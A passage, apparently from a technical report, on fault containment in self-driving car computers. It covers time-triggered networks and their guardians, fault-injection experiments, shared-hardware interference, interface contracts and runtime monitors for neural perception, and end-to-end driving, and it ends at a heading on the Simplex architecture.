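The map program continues in its next two windows and finishes 49 milliseconds after the start. Planning uses the old map data for two cycles but meets its 17-millisecond deadline in both. If each program had instead kept the processor until it finished, the map program would have run until 15 milliseconds and planning until 21, four milliseconds late. An endless loop in the map program would then have prevented planning from ever running.

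This protection leaves the processor idle for a quarter of the time, because the four programs usually need only 15 of the 20 milliseconds. The protection depends on how the programs communicate. If the planning program requested map data and waited for the reply, the delay would spread through the channel despite the timer, so the planning program has to work with whatever data it already has.

Partitions contain software faults but do little against a broken chip or a failed power supply, which stops every partition at once. Kopetz describes a computer with six partitions, two of them safety-critical. Those two depend on a deliberately simple connecting unit and not on the more complex one that serves the others. This limits the harm that the less critical programs can do, but he still counts the whole chip as a single fault-containment region. To survive the loss of a chip, the car needs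 several computers, which share a network.

### A timetable for the network

On many networks, a computer can send whenever it has something to report. If two computers start to send together on the Controller Area Network (CAN), which is common in cars, the message with the lower number goes first and the other waits. Delays therefore grow with traffic, and a faulty computer that keeps sending low-numbered messages can hold up all the others. Even without a fault, a network that works with four computers may fail after engineers add a fifth, because on rare occasions all five try to send at once. *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2003) gives this example to explain why its design has no competition for the network.

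In the Time-Triggered Architecture, every computer has a clock that agrees with the others, and a copy of the same timetable. Time on the network consists of rounds, and each computer has one slot to send in during each round. There is no central clock. Each computer compares the moment when a message arrives with the moment in the timetable, and uses the differences to correct its own clock. In the prototypes, the clocks agreed to within a millionth of a second. (How they stay together when one of them is faulty is a separate question.)

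Each computer on the network, called a node, has a host that runs the application and a communication controller that handles the network. The two exchange data through a small memory. The planning unit's host writes its latest braking command into this memory whenever the command is ready. The controller copies and sends the command at a fixed time, and the controllers in the other nodes write it into their own memories at another fixed time, replacing the previous command. The braking unit's host reads it when needed.

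No signal in this process lets one host interrupt or delay another. If the planning host crashes, its controller still sends the old command on time, and the braking host keeps running without waiting. Kopetz and Bauer call this interface a temporal firewall. With an event queue, by contrast, a receiver has to handle each message and can fall behind if too many arrive.

The timetable can repeat quickly. Kopetz and Bauer calculate that a message could take 20 microseconds, followed by a five-microsecond gap, so ten nodes could each send once every 250 microseconds. A car at 120 kilometres per hour moves about eight millimetres in that time.

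This predictability makes the network less flexible, because the designers have to decide which components may send, and when, before the car leaves the factory. Rushby notes that most such networks can switch between several timetables, for example to one designed for use after a major function has failed. But the designers still have to write each timetable in advance, whereas the order holons in a factory can request new offers whenever a machine breaks.

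### How the network handles each type of failure

A timetable alone does not stop a node from sending at the wrong time, which is known as the "babbling idiot" failure. In early fault-injection experiments, Kopetz's group found that preventing it requires an independent guardian for the node. The guardian connects the node to the network during its slot and disconnects it for the rest of the round. If a node in a network of four transmits constantly, the others lose only its quarter of the round.

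The guardian must not fail together with the node it watches, and the number of chips this takes depends on the wiring. In a bus, all nodes share a pair of cables, and the guardians sit beside the nodes. Full independence then requires three chips per node, one for the node and one for the guardian on each cable. In a star, each node has its own line to two central couplers, which contain the guardians. Ten nodes need 30 chips in a bus but only 12 in a star.

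To save money, the bus prototype had the guardians on the same chip as the node. Kopetz and Bauer consider this enough for a machine that can stop safely after a failure, but they recommend the star for one that has to keep operating, such as the motorway car.

Rushby describes a weakness in the cheaper bus guardians, which have their own clocks but rely on their node's controller to signal the start of each round. If a faulty controller sends this signal at the wrong time, the guardian opens at the wrong time, and the node may destroy another node's message. The other nodes then exclude the faulty node, and possibly the healthy one whose message they did not receive. The guardian limits how far the signal's timing can shift, which makes such a collision unlikely to happen even once and prevents the node from causing another. The SAFEbus network in the Boeing 777 avoids the problem by giving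 each node two complete interfaces that guard each other, which costs a few hundred dollars per node.

Masquerading is a failure in which one node sends messages that appear to come from another. On CAN, a number in each message identifies it, so a faulty sensing unit could send what looks like a braking command from the planning unit. Messages in a time-triggered network do not need a sender's address, because receivers identify the sender by arrival time. They treat anything that arrives in the sensing unit's slot as sensing data. To imitate the planning unit, the sensing unit would have to send in the planning unit's slot, but its guardian disconnects it during that slot.

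An attacker who takes over the planning unit can still send harmful commands in the right time slot. Encryption can stop outsiders from forging or altering messages, but it uses processor time and can delay delivery. SEDAN, a design by Ranjbar and colleagues, chooses encryption key lengths for a time-triggered network so that every critical message still meets its deadline. It met all of these deadlines in experiments with data from a Chevrolet Camaro.

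Crashes and omissions, in which a node sends nothing, are easier to detect. Every other node finds the slot empty and removes the sender from its list of working nodes. In a car with one computer at each wheel, the brake at the failed wheel releases, and the other three computers redistribute its braking force to their own wheels.

This becomes harder if the failure affects only one direction. Suppose the right rear computer can receive messages but its outgoing line has broken. The other three treat it as failed and redistribute the braking force, while it keeps braking according to the old distribution. Kopetz and Bauer suspect that such a disagreement could cause a fatal accident if it lasted more than a few cycles.

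Nodes send their lists along with their messages so that the network can tell whether the sender or the receiver is at fault. As Blanc, Bonastre and Gil explain in *Dependability assessment of by-wire control systems using fault injection*, a node that has just sent a message compares its own list with the list from the next node. If the lists disagree about whether the message arrived, the sender also checks the list from the node after that. If both later nodes have removed the sender from their lists, the sender is at fault and withdraws. If only the first has removed it, that first node is at fault. The architecture allows two rounds for this, which take half a millisecond in the ten-node network.

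Slightly-off-specification failures are the hardest to contain. In Kopetz's brake example of such a failure, some receivers accept a borderline message and others reject it. A guardian that only connects and disconnects the line may let the message through, and the lists that help with crashes can then make the problem worse.

Suppose nodes A, B, C and D send in that order, and A has a fault that produces a borderline message. B and C accept it, but D rejects it and removes A from its list. D's list now differs from those of B and C, so D rejects their messages too. Before D sends, its controller checks whether D agrees with the majority. D does not, so it has to restart even though it had no fault. A, which caused the disagreement, is still on the network.

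Star couplers can prevent this because each message passes through them before it reaches the other nodes. The patent *Handling errors in an error-tolerant distributed computer system* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2006) describes a guardian that turns a borderline message into either a correct one or one that every node can recognise as faulty. In the example, B, C and D would then all accept A's message or all reject it.

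### Injecting faults on the bus and in the star

Researchers tested these mechanisms from 2000 to 2002 in a European project called Fault Injection for TTA. The project aimed to find weaknesses in the architecture and evaluate ways to correct them, according to its description on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Groups in Austria, Sweden, Spain and the Czech Republic used different methods. In Vienna, software changed values inside the communication controller. At Chalmers University in Sweden, researchers bombarded a chip with heavy ions, which disturbed its circuits in places they could not choose. In Valencia, Blanc and colleagues forced false signals onto the controller's pins.

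The bus did not contain every fault. *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (2003) describes tests on networks of four and five nodes, with only one node exposed to radiation. Faults in that node made the others disagree and endangered correctly working nodes and the whole network. A related paper, *Protocol Membership Agreement in Distributed Communication System* (2003), traces the disagreements to slightly-off-specification timing and to messages whose values looked different to different receivers.

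Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003) then compared the two types of wiring in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*. On the bus, both software-injected and heavy-ion faults in a single node spread errors to correct nodes. Nodes whose record differed from the majority's had to restart. When the researchers repeated the experiments with star couplers, they observed no spread of errors.

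The faults were the same in both cases, so the comparison is good evidence that the couplers caused the difference. It fits the wider results Kopetz summarised a year later. A guardian beside each node raised the ratio of silent to non-silent failures from about 50 to one to about 1,000 to one. With independent guardians in the centre, the researchers had not yet seen a non-silent failure.

The researchers injected faults into a node, so the result does not show what happens when a coupler fails. The architecture's fault hypothesis assumes that a coupler may lose messages but cannot create them. Rushby thinks an active coupler is probably less reliable than a plain cable, which is why the design has two couplers. The experiments were also not fully independent of the design, since Ademaj and Bauer worked at the university in Vienna where Kopetz's group developed it.

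The cause of the trouble on the bus is also open to interpretation. *Protocol Membership Agreement in Distributed Communication System* partly attributes it to overly strict rules about which nodes had to leave the network. On this view, designers could have relaxed the rules as well as changing the wiring. But Rushby points out a trade-off. Most hardware faults pass by themselves, so a network that excludes nodes quickly will lose some that would soon have recovered, while one that waits leaves faulty nodes connected for longer.

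### The DECOS experiments

A later European project, DECOS (Dependable Embedded Components and Systems), combined partitions inside each computer with a time-triggered network between them. *Towards a DECOS Fault Injection Platform for Time-Triggered Systems*, by Eriksson, Vinter and colleagues, describes a test platform built around a commercial device that disturbs the network's cables with false signals or random noise. The device can roughly imitate the interference from a relay in a car's indicators or from lightning near an aircraft. In their example network, four nodes each had a slot of 625 microseconds, so a round took 2.5 milliseconds.

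Vinter and colleagues used this equipment to test the software and hardware that combine messages from duplicate nodes. Three nodes ran the same counting program, and a fourth compared their messages. Many disturbances do no harm because the network is idle most of the time, so the team calculated how many would hit a message:

share of disturbances that damage a message = ¾ × (*b* + *f* − 1) / *s*

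Here *b*, *f* and *s* are the lengths of the disturbance, a message and a slot, in microseconds. The formula includes a factor of ¾ because the team analysed messages from three of the four nodes. With 35-microsecond messages, a 1-microsecond disturbance causes damage about 4 per cent of the time, and a 500-microsecond disturbance about 64 per cent.

In the longest test, the team injected more than 4.5 million 500-microsecond bursts of noise over about 64 hours. By the formula, nearly 2.9 million of them hit a message. The count continued correctly throughout. If each hit was an independent trial, the true failure rate is at most about one in a million hits, at 95 per cent confidence. However, noise is a fairly easy fault to handle, because a randomly damaged message usually no longer matches its checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents.

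The team also made one of the three nodes send wrong values in correctly formed messages. The effect depended on how the receiver combined the three nodes' values. One of the wrong values was "not a number", a code computers use for the result of an impossible calculation. A single wrong bit can turn 1.5 into this code. Averaging it with two good numbers also gives "not a number", so one faulty node spoiled the combined result. A stricter method accepted a value only if all three copies were identical and otherwise kept the previous one. Vinter and colleagues suggest that the median could be a useful alternative to the average.

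Timing and checksums could not have stopped this error, because the message arrived on time and undamaged. The interface between the units determines what a receiver may require of the values themselves. The tests also examined the network and the combining of messages, so they are not evidence of how well the partitions inside a DECOS computer contain faults.

### Shared hardware in computers that run learned models

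The example schedule with four programs was for a processor that runs one program at a time. The neural networks in a self-driving car need more computing power than such a processor provides, so designers use chips with several processor cores, often together with a graphics processor, which does many similar calculations at once. Programs on different cores run at the same time and can slow each other down, even when each has its own core and protected memory addresses, because the cores share other parts of the chip.

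One such part is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose the planning program's usual six milliseconds consist of 5.5 milliseconds of calculation and 50,000 cache reads at 10 nanoseconds each. A neural network on another core processes camera images and fills the cache with them, which pushes out the planning data. The planning program must then fetch its data from main memory, at 100 nanoseconds per read. If this happens to every read, planning takes 10.5 milliseconds. Its window is only seven milliseconds, so it misses its deadline if more than about 11,000 reads go to main memory.

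In this example, the image program has not read or changed the planning program's data, and it has not exceeded its allotted time. The memory protection and the timer both work as intended, but the timer now stops the planning program even though that program has no fault.

Reserving part of the cache for each program prevents the images from pushing out the planning data. It does not help when both programs need main memory, which can serve only a limited number of requests at a time. The connection to main memory is like a network without a timetable, where a program's delay depends on what the others send.

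The operating system can limit this by giving each core a budget of memory requests, which works much like a guardian. Suppose the memory can serve at least 20,000 requests per millisecond in the worst case. If the operating system pauses the image program's core after 14,000 requests in any millisecond, at least 6,000 remain for planning. But memory is much slower in the worst case than on average, so safe budgets leave a lot of its capacity unused. The simplest remedy, pausing all other cores while the planning program runs, gives up most of the benefit of having several cores.

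Graphics processors raise the same problem on a larger scale. Several neural networks may share one, and a large job from one network can delay a small but urgent job from another. One way to divide a graphics processor among them is Ranjbar and colleagues' method of using larger networks for the quantities that matter most to safety. The method looks for the cheapest set of networks that keeps the vehicle safe:

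minimise *C*(*θ*), subject to *R*ₖ(*θ*) ⊆ *X*safe for every step *k*

Here *θ* is the sizes of the networks, and *C*(*θ*) is the graphics-processor time or memory they use. *R*ₖ(*θ*) is the set of all states the vehicle could be in at step *k*, given the errors that networks of those sizes may make, and *X*safe is the set of safe states. To avoid trying every combination, the researchers increase the assumed error in one quantity at a time and measure how much the set of possible states grows. If an error in the car's sideways position makes the set grow quickly, they give more computing power to the network that estimates this position and less to less important networks.

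The method assigns each network a share of the processor but does not stop a network from using more. In the racing-car simulation, Ranjbar and colleagues measured how far the car strayed from its path, not how much the networks slowed each other down. The calculation allows for estimates that are wrong by a limited amount but not for estimates that arrive late.

The same paper describes another design that does allow for delay. A small network in the vehicle produces quick, rough estimates, and a larger one on a remote computer produces better estimates that arrive later. The controller combines them and accounts for both the errors and the delays. In driving benchmarks, the vehicle strayed less from its path than with either network alone. For the motorway car, the small network would have to be good enough by itself, since the connection to a remote computer can fail.

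If designers cannot rule out delays on shared hardware, they can make them detectable. Kopetz and Bauer attach the time of observation to each measurement and treat the value as valid only for a limited period, which depends on how quickly the value changes. If the gap to a lorry is closing at 10 metres per second and the planning unit can tolerate an error of 0.5 metres, a measured distance is valid for 50 milliseconds. When an overloaded graphics processor delivers a distance that is 80 milliseconds old, the gap has shrunk by 0.8 metres, and the planning unit discards the value.

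The delay then has the same effect as a missing message, which the rest of the system can handle. But if the graphics processor stays overloaded, the planning unit has to discard every measurement, so the car needs a fallback unit that can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without that processor.

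## What must an interface promise when the unit behind it is learned?

Guardians, partitions and checksums can ensure that a message reaches the planning unit on time and undamaged, but they cannot show that its content is true. Engineers address this by specifying at the interface what the sender must deliver and what the receiver may rely on. This specification can be nearly complete for a unit with hand-written rules, but nobody has written a complete one for a neural network that recognises people in pictures. Some researchers now replace the missing parts with statistical guarantees, and some developers prefer to do without internal interfaces.

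### Format, timing, meaning and behaviour

An interface specification can fix four things: format, timing, meaning and behaviour. Format is the layout of the bits. Timing is when messages arrive and how old they may be. Meaning covers the unit of measurement, the point from which the sender measures, and the moment of observation. Behaviour is how the output must relate to the actual state of the world.

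Kopetz and Suri, in *Compositional Design of RT Systems*, make a similar distinction. Their operational specification covers format, timing and an automatic test of each incoming message, and it must be exact because computers carry it out. A separate model, written for people, explains what the data mean. If two units use different formats, engineers can put a converter between them, but a difference in meaning needs human intervention. *Achieving System-of-Systems Interoperability Levels* separates the same two problems on a scale with more levels. At the syntactic level, two systems extract the same items from the same bits. They draw the same conclusions from those items only at the semantic level above it.

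*Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (2016), edited by Kopetz, Bondavalli and Bouchenak, explains that bits alone are not enough, because data carry information only together with an explanation of how to read them. A European system reads a temperature of 40 as Celsius and an American one may read it as Fahrenheit, so the same number can give them different information. In the motorway car, the sensing unit might measure distances from a camera behind the windscreen, while the planning unit assumes they start at the front bumper, two metres ahead. Both programs would work as written, but the car would follow lorries two metres closer than its designers intended.

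The time of observation is part of the explanation too. Kopetz (2025), in *A short Note on Data versus Information*, defines an item of information by four components: a subject, a predicate, an object and the time at which the proposition is valid. Kopetz and Steiner (2024), in *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show what happens when a computer ignores the last of these. A car travels at 25 metres per second towards a rock 100 metres away. To stop in that distance it must brake at

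*v*² / 2*d* = 625 / 200 = 3.125 metres per second squared

The computer takes one second to produce this result, and by then the rock is 75 metres away. If the car now brakes at 3.125 metres per second squared, it hits the rock at 12.5 metres per second, or 45 kilometres per hour, even though the measurement and the arithmetic were both correct. To avoid this, the computer must base the braking rate on where the car will be when the brakes act. At 75 metres, the required rate is 4.17 metres per second squared. The computer must therefore know in advance when its command will take effect, which is why Kopetz and Steiner prefer a network with a fixed timetable. They say the problem is acute in object recognition by AI because computing times are long.

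### Assume-guarantee contracts

Pazzi's part-whole rule settles which unit may command which. An assume-guarantee contract covers what a unit has to do in return for what it receives. It is a pair *C* = (*A*, *G*), in which *A* and *G* are sets of behaviours, and a behaviour is a full record of the values at the interface over time. *A* contains the behaviours that the designers expect of the unit's environment, and *G* contains those that they accept from the unit. If *M* is the set of behaviours that the unit can produce, it meets the contract when

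*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

Everything the unit does is acceptable as long as the environment satisfies the assumption. If the assumption fails, the contract does not constrain the unit.

A unit with contract (*A*′, *G*′) can replace one with contract (*A*, *G*) if *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*, meaning that the replacement assumes no more and guarantees no less. A braking unit that stops the car within 55 metres on wet or dry roads can replace one that needs 60 metres and a dry road.

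To combine two contracts, engineers first add to each guarantee all the behaviours that violate its assumption, which makes no difference to which units meet it. The contract for the pair is then

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

where ¬ means everything outside the set. The pair delivers both guarantees. It needs both assumptions, except where one unit's guarantee already secures what the other assumes. If the planning unit assumes fresh distances and the sensing unit guarantees them, the rest of the car does not have to.

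Two units can both fail without breaking their contracts if each one's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose the sensing unit guarantees a complete list of objects only while the car drives at 30 metres per second or less, and the planning unit guarantees to stay within that limit only while the list is complete. If the car is driving at 35 metres per second and the list is missing an object, both assumptions are false, so neither unit has broken its contract. Designers can avoid this by making each guarantee depend only on what the other unit did up to the previous step. If the car then starts within the speed limit and with a complete list, both guarantees hold at every later step.

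*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) was an early proposal to use such contracts for systems that contain neural networks. The difficulty since then has been finding a guarantee *G* that a network meets.

### A message that passes every check

Here is an invented contract for the object list that the motorway car's sensing unit sends to its planning unit. It assumes daylight, visibility of at least 300 metres and a speed of at most 30 metres per second.

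| Level | What the sensing unit guarantees | Can the planning unit check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Up to 64 objects, each with a type, position and speed, followed by a checksum | Yes |
| Timing | A new list every 100 milliseconds, no more than 150 milliseconds old on arrival | Yes, if their clocks agree |
| Meaning | Distances in metres from the front bumper, at the moment the camera took the image | Only indirectly, for example by comparison with another sensor |
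| Behaviour | Every person and vehicle on the road within 150 metres is in the list, within one metre of its true position | No |

At 30 metres per second, the car may travel 4.5 metres between the image and the arrival of the list. The planning unit then uses that list until the next one arrives 100 milliseconds later, when the car may be 7.5 metres from where it was at the time of the image. The planning unit can correct for this movement in the way Kopetz and Steiner recommend. The remaining error comes from any change in speed since the image. If the lorry ahead has been braking at eight metres per second squared for the full 250 milliseconds, the corrected distance is wrong by 25 centimetres.

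Suppose a driver has left a broken-down car and is walking in the lane 80 metres ahead. The sensing unit sends a list that places three vehicles correctly but omits the pedestrian. The checksum matches, the list is 120 milliseconds old, and each vehicle has moved a plausible distance since the previous list. Kopetz and Suri call such a message insidious because it is incorrect but the receiver's checks permit it. They note that identifying an insidious message takes a global judgement. The planning unit cannot make that judgement because it has only the list.

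A single omission need not be fatal. Braking hard, at eight metres per second squared, the car stops in about 56 metres. Allowing 4.5 metres for the age of the list leaves a margin of 19 metres, and each list that omits the pedestrian uses up three metres of it. The car can therefore still stop in time after six consecutive omissions, but not after seven. This suggests that it would still be useful to guarantee only that no seven consecutive lists omit the same person.

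Seven images taken within a second show the same person in the same clothes under the same low sun, so whatever causes the network to miss the pedestrian in the first image will probably cause it to miss them in the others. If the network missed a pedestrian in one image out of ten, the chance of seven misses in a row would be one in ten million only if the misses were independent.

### Why the gap is hard to close

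The behaviour guarantee in the table depends on the meaning of "person". Designers would have to decide whether the word includes a motorcyclist lying beside the bike, a worker visible only from the waist up, or a life-size photograph on the back of a van. Kopetz and Suri attribute this difficulty to the natural environment, which has an unlimited number of properties. Any description of a unit that takes input from that environment has to rely on human understanding, and they give "drive at a safe speed" as an example of a concept that is hard to define formally. Engineers can instead test the network against labelled pictures, which then serve as the specification but cover only the cases that somebody thought to collect.

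Many networks attach a confidence score to each object they detect, and a planning unit could use it to decide how cautiously to drive. The score is calibrated if

P(detection is correct | score = *p*) = *p*

for every *p*, so that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. A score can satisfy this on average and still mislead. Suppose that among 10,000 detections with a score of 0.9, 9,500 come from clear weather, where 92 per cent are correct, and 500 from fog, where 52 per cent are correct. The overall figure is exactly 90 per cent, but in fog the score is little better than a coin toss. And a pedestrian whom the network misses altogether has no score.

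*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned control, adds that even well-calibrated uncertainty helps only if downstream units represent it and act on it. An interface that carries positions without confidence scores discards that uncertainty.

Retraining changes a unit's behaviour even when the format and timing of its interface stay the same. If an old network misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test and the retrained network misses 60, the new network is better on average. But if the old network detected 25 of the 60 pedestrians the new one misses, the new one fails the replacement rule, which requires it to be at least as good in every case.

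Replacing a network with a more accurate one can make the car less safe. If the old network placed lorries a metre too near, engineers may have shortened the target following distance by a metre to compensate, and with the new network the car would follow a metre too close. The 2026 survey therefore holds that evidence for one configuration cannot be assumed to remain valid after a material change.

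### Contracts for neural perception

Engineers can derive a specification by working backwards from the safety requirement. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the network out of the model and compute the weakest assumption about its outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe. This assumption describes the output sequences of every network that would be good enough. They demonstrated the method on an autonomous aircraft with a network that processes camera images. Because the assumption does not depend on any particular network, engineers can keep it when they retrain, but they still need to check separately whether their network satisfies it.

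Other researchers start from measurements of a real network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a map *M* that assigns to each true state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of permitted outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every environment the contract covers, the network's output for state *x* lies in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: the system stays within its safety limits if the controller receives any output in *M*(*x*).

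The conditions conflict because a large *M*(*x*) is easy for the network to satisfy but may permit outputs that crash the aircraft. When the team's algorithm cannot prove safety, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the environments in which the network performs worst, and fits a new contract to the rest. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample.

The team applied it in simulation to an aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 kilometres away and to a drone flying through a series of gates.

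| | Aircraft landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light and angle of the sun | Ambient light and fog |
| Sampled outputs inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Test flights in the approved conditions | 30, all safe | 20, all safe |
| Test flights in other conditions | 10, of which 8 unsafe | 20, of which 19 unsafe |

The approved conditions for landing had an irregular shape. In nearly normal ambient light, glare at certain sun angles hid the runway markings, while in dimmer light the sun at the same angles helped. Setting only a minimum and maximum brightness would have approved some dangerous conditions and excluded some safe ones. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 test landings from there violated the safety limits.

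The safety proof applies only if every output lies inside the contract, and 7.6 per cent of the sampled landing outputs did not. At ten images per second, that would be about 45 a minute. Conformance was higher on the test flights, at 98.6 per cent for the aircraft and 93.6 per cent for the drone, and occasional bad estimates evidently did little harm. But the evidence that they did little harm comes from the test flights and not from the proof, and 30 safe landings show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 per cent.

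More samples would help less than one might hope. To be confident to a level of 1 − *δ* that the true conformance is no more than *ε* below the measured one, the team needs

*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / 2*ε*²

samples. With *ε* at 1 per cent and *δ* at 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 34,500, and the team used 40,000. Reducing *ε* to 0.01 per cent would take 345 million. The formula also assumes that conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

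Conformal prediction is another way to bound a network's errors. Engineers measure the error on, say, 999 test images and take the 990th smallest as the bound. If the next image comes from the same source as the test images, its error has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound. A single bound for all situations tends to be too loose, because the hardest situations determine it. A network may locate a lorry to within half a metre at close range and five metres at long range, and a planning unit that always allows for five metres will brake unnecessarily.

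*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state. This gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose how to group the states, and reports less excess caution in two further case studies.

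These bounds treat the network as a closed box. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) also model the images it receives. Most earlier work tested whether a network's output stays acceptable when each pixel changes slightly. But when a car moves half a metre sideways, many pixels change a lot and in a coordinated way, which a limit on each pixel describes poorly. The team computes which images can result from a range of positions, then uses them to compute every state the system could reach. They proved the method sound and tested it on benchmark control problems, which are far simpler than motorway driving.

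*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) argues that contracts containing probabilities or neural networks are not a complete or straightforward way to specify vision-based systems. Its method verifies a model that represents the probabilities of perception errors as ranges instead of single numbers. It then separately validates the system in the environment where it will operate, so that the guarantee does not depend on the original test data alone.

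A bound on position errors does not cover the missing pedestrian, just as it does not cover the missing trailer. A contract can cover omissions only if the outputs it permits include the empty list.

### Contracts and monitors on the road

A perception contract maps true states to outputs, but a moving car knows only the output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse:

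*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* | *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

This is the set of true states that could have produced the output *y*. The controller acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were real. If the network reports a gap of 60 metres in fog, and gaps from 45 to 70 metres can produce that output, the car behaves as if the gap were 45 metres.

The team tested this in a simulator with a car that used two neural networks to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It selected 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had violated its safety limits. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of them, and those journeys took 2.8 per cent longer on average. The small delay matters as much as the 33 successes, because always braking would also have kept the car safe.

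In the other 12 scenarios, the computed set did not always contain the true state. The team trained a third neural network to predict the set instead of deriving it from a proven contract, so the safeguard has the same weakness as the networks it corrects. Experts also have to specify in advance which environmental conditions matter.

In principle, the reverse contract can deal with omissions. If the network sometimes misses a stationary vehicle more than 60 metres away in fog, an empty list does not rule out a vehicle just beyond that distance. A car that brakes at three metres per second squared can stop within 60 metres from about 19 metres per second, or 68 kilometres per hour, so it should drive no faster even when the list is empty. This approach works only if engineers know the distance at which misses begin.

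Monitors can also check for signs that the network is not coping with its inputs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues suggest using their weakest assumption as a monitor that raises an alarm when the network's outputs leave the safe set. This could catch a lorry that vanishes and reappears from one list to the next. It is less help with a pedestrian whom the network never detects, because the lists look just like those from an empty road.

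An out-of-distribution detector examines the input instead, measuring how much the current image differs from the training images and raising an alarm when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also produces more false alarms. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means 360 alarms an hour, and the car cannot make a controlled stop for each one. Waiting until an alarm has lasted a full second would remove many of them, but the car would travel 30 metres before reacting to a real one. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to danger. A lorry with a bizarre advertisement may be easy to detect despite looking unfamiliar, while a pale trailer against a pale sky may resemble thousands of training images of empty road.

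The test flights by Li and colleagues suggest roughly how well a monitor could do by checking the conditions instead of the image. If it had refused every flight outside the approved conditions, it would have prevented 8 unsafe landings and 19 unsafe drone flights, but also 2 landings and 1 drone flight that turned out to be safe. All 50 flights it would have allowed were safe. The samples are small, and the simulator supplied exact values for light and fog, which a real aircraft would have to measure.

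### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end design removes the interface between perception and planning. One network receives the camera images and produces steering commands or a path. Its layers pass each other thousands of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from an engineer's specification.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, cite an early example from 2016, in which Nvidia engineers trained a network to steer a car directly from camera images. The Nvidia team argued that training the whole chain together would improve the driving itself, whereas a modular design improves intermediate results that people chose, such as the detection of lane markings. Tesla took up the approach on a much larger scale in 2024. The company says a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets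 in its driver-assistance software.

The missing pedestrian shows why developers find end-to-end networks attractive. Suppose the sensing unit gives a possible person in the lane a score of 0.4, but the interface passes on only objects that score at least 0.5. The planning unit then receives nothing about that person. In an end-to-end network, the weak evidence can still reach the layers that set the speed, and the car can slow down a little until later images show whether someone is there. An object list also has no field for whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, unless the designers added one.

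A second advantage of joint training is that it weights errors by their effect on driving, because engineers train the whole network on how well it drives. A detector trained separately may treat a one-metre error as equally bad at 10 metres and at 150, although only the error at 10 metres affects the braking.

Designers of modular cars can recover some of this by widening the interface, for example by sending scores and uncertain regions along with the objects. Each addition gives the planning unit more information, but also means engineers have more guarantees to specify and test.

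The first argument for keeping the modules is that engineers can test each one separately. They can compare the sensing unit's object list with the real road before the planning unit exists, and they can test the planning unit on invented lists describing situations too dangerous to stage. After a car hits a pedestrian, the recorded list shows whether the sensing unit missed him or the planning unit failed to respond to him. With an end-to-end car, engineers can replay the images and reproduce the wrong path, but they have no intermediate result with an agreed meaning to compare with the road.

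Fenn and colleagues classify the end-to-end network as a single-channel design, in which one element inherits all the safety requirements of the function. They point out that there is no broadly accepted way to determine how often a learned component fails. They think such a design may be acceptable when safety requirements are low, but is unlikely to be acceptable when they are moderate or higher. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the target for critical tasks at around one failure in 100 million hours and considers this impossible with today's AI components. He also sees a gradual shift from end-to-end designs to modular ones. This trend is less clear than he suggests, because he is proposing a modular architecture himself and Tesla moved in the opposite direction.

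The objection about failure rates also applies to modular cars, because their sensing units are neural networks too. The 2026 survey describes systems whose components are individually verified but fail when combined because their assumptions or interfaces do not match. In the example of the missing pedestrian, the planning unit could have passed all its own tests. For learned perception, the main benefit of a modular design is that it gives engineers a place to measure errors and add a check, though the boundary does not stop an error that nobody can detect there.

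Some designs combine the two approaches by training the whole network together but having it output an object list as well as a path. If only the list reaches the planning layers, engineers can test it and write a contract for it, but the design again loses whatever the list leaves out. If the planning layers also receive the network's internal numbers, the list doesn't fully determine the path, so it may include a pedestrian whom the chosen path doesn't account for or omit one whom the path avoids.

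Even a fully end-to-end car has an interface where the planned path leaves the network. A contract there can use terms that engineers know how to define, such as lane position, speed and the sharpness of a turn. A separate safety channel can then check the path if it has its own information about what is on the road.

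## How can simpler units check and replace a learned controller?

A separate safety channel has to reject a learned controller's unsafe commands and have another unit ready to drive. Engineers call the learned controller the doer, the unit that screens its commands the checker, and the unit that takes over the fallback. In the motorway car, the doer is the learned planning unit or an end-to-end network. This design is attractive because engineers don't have to verify the doer if they can verify the checker and the fallback. Those two units have to be much simpler than the doer to make that possible.

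### The Simplex architecture

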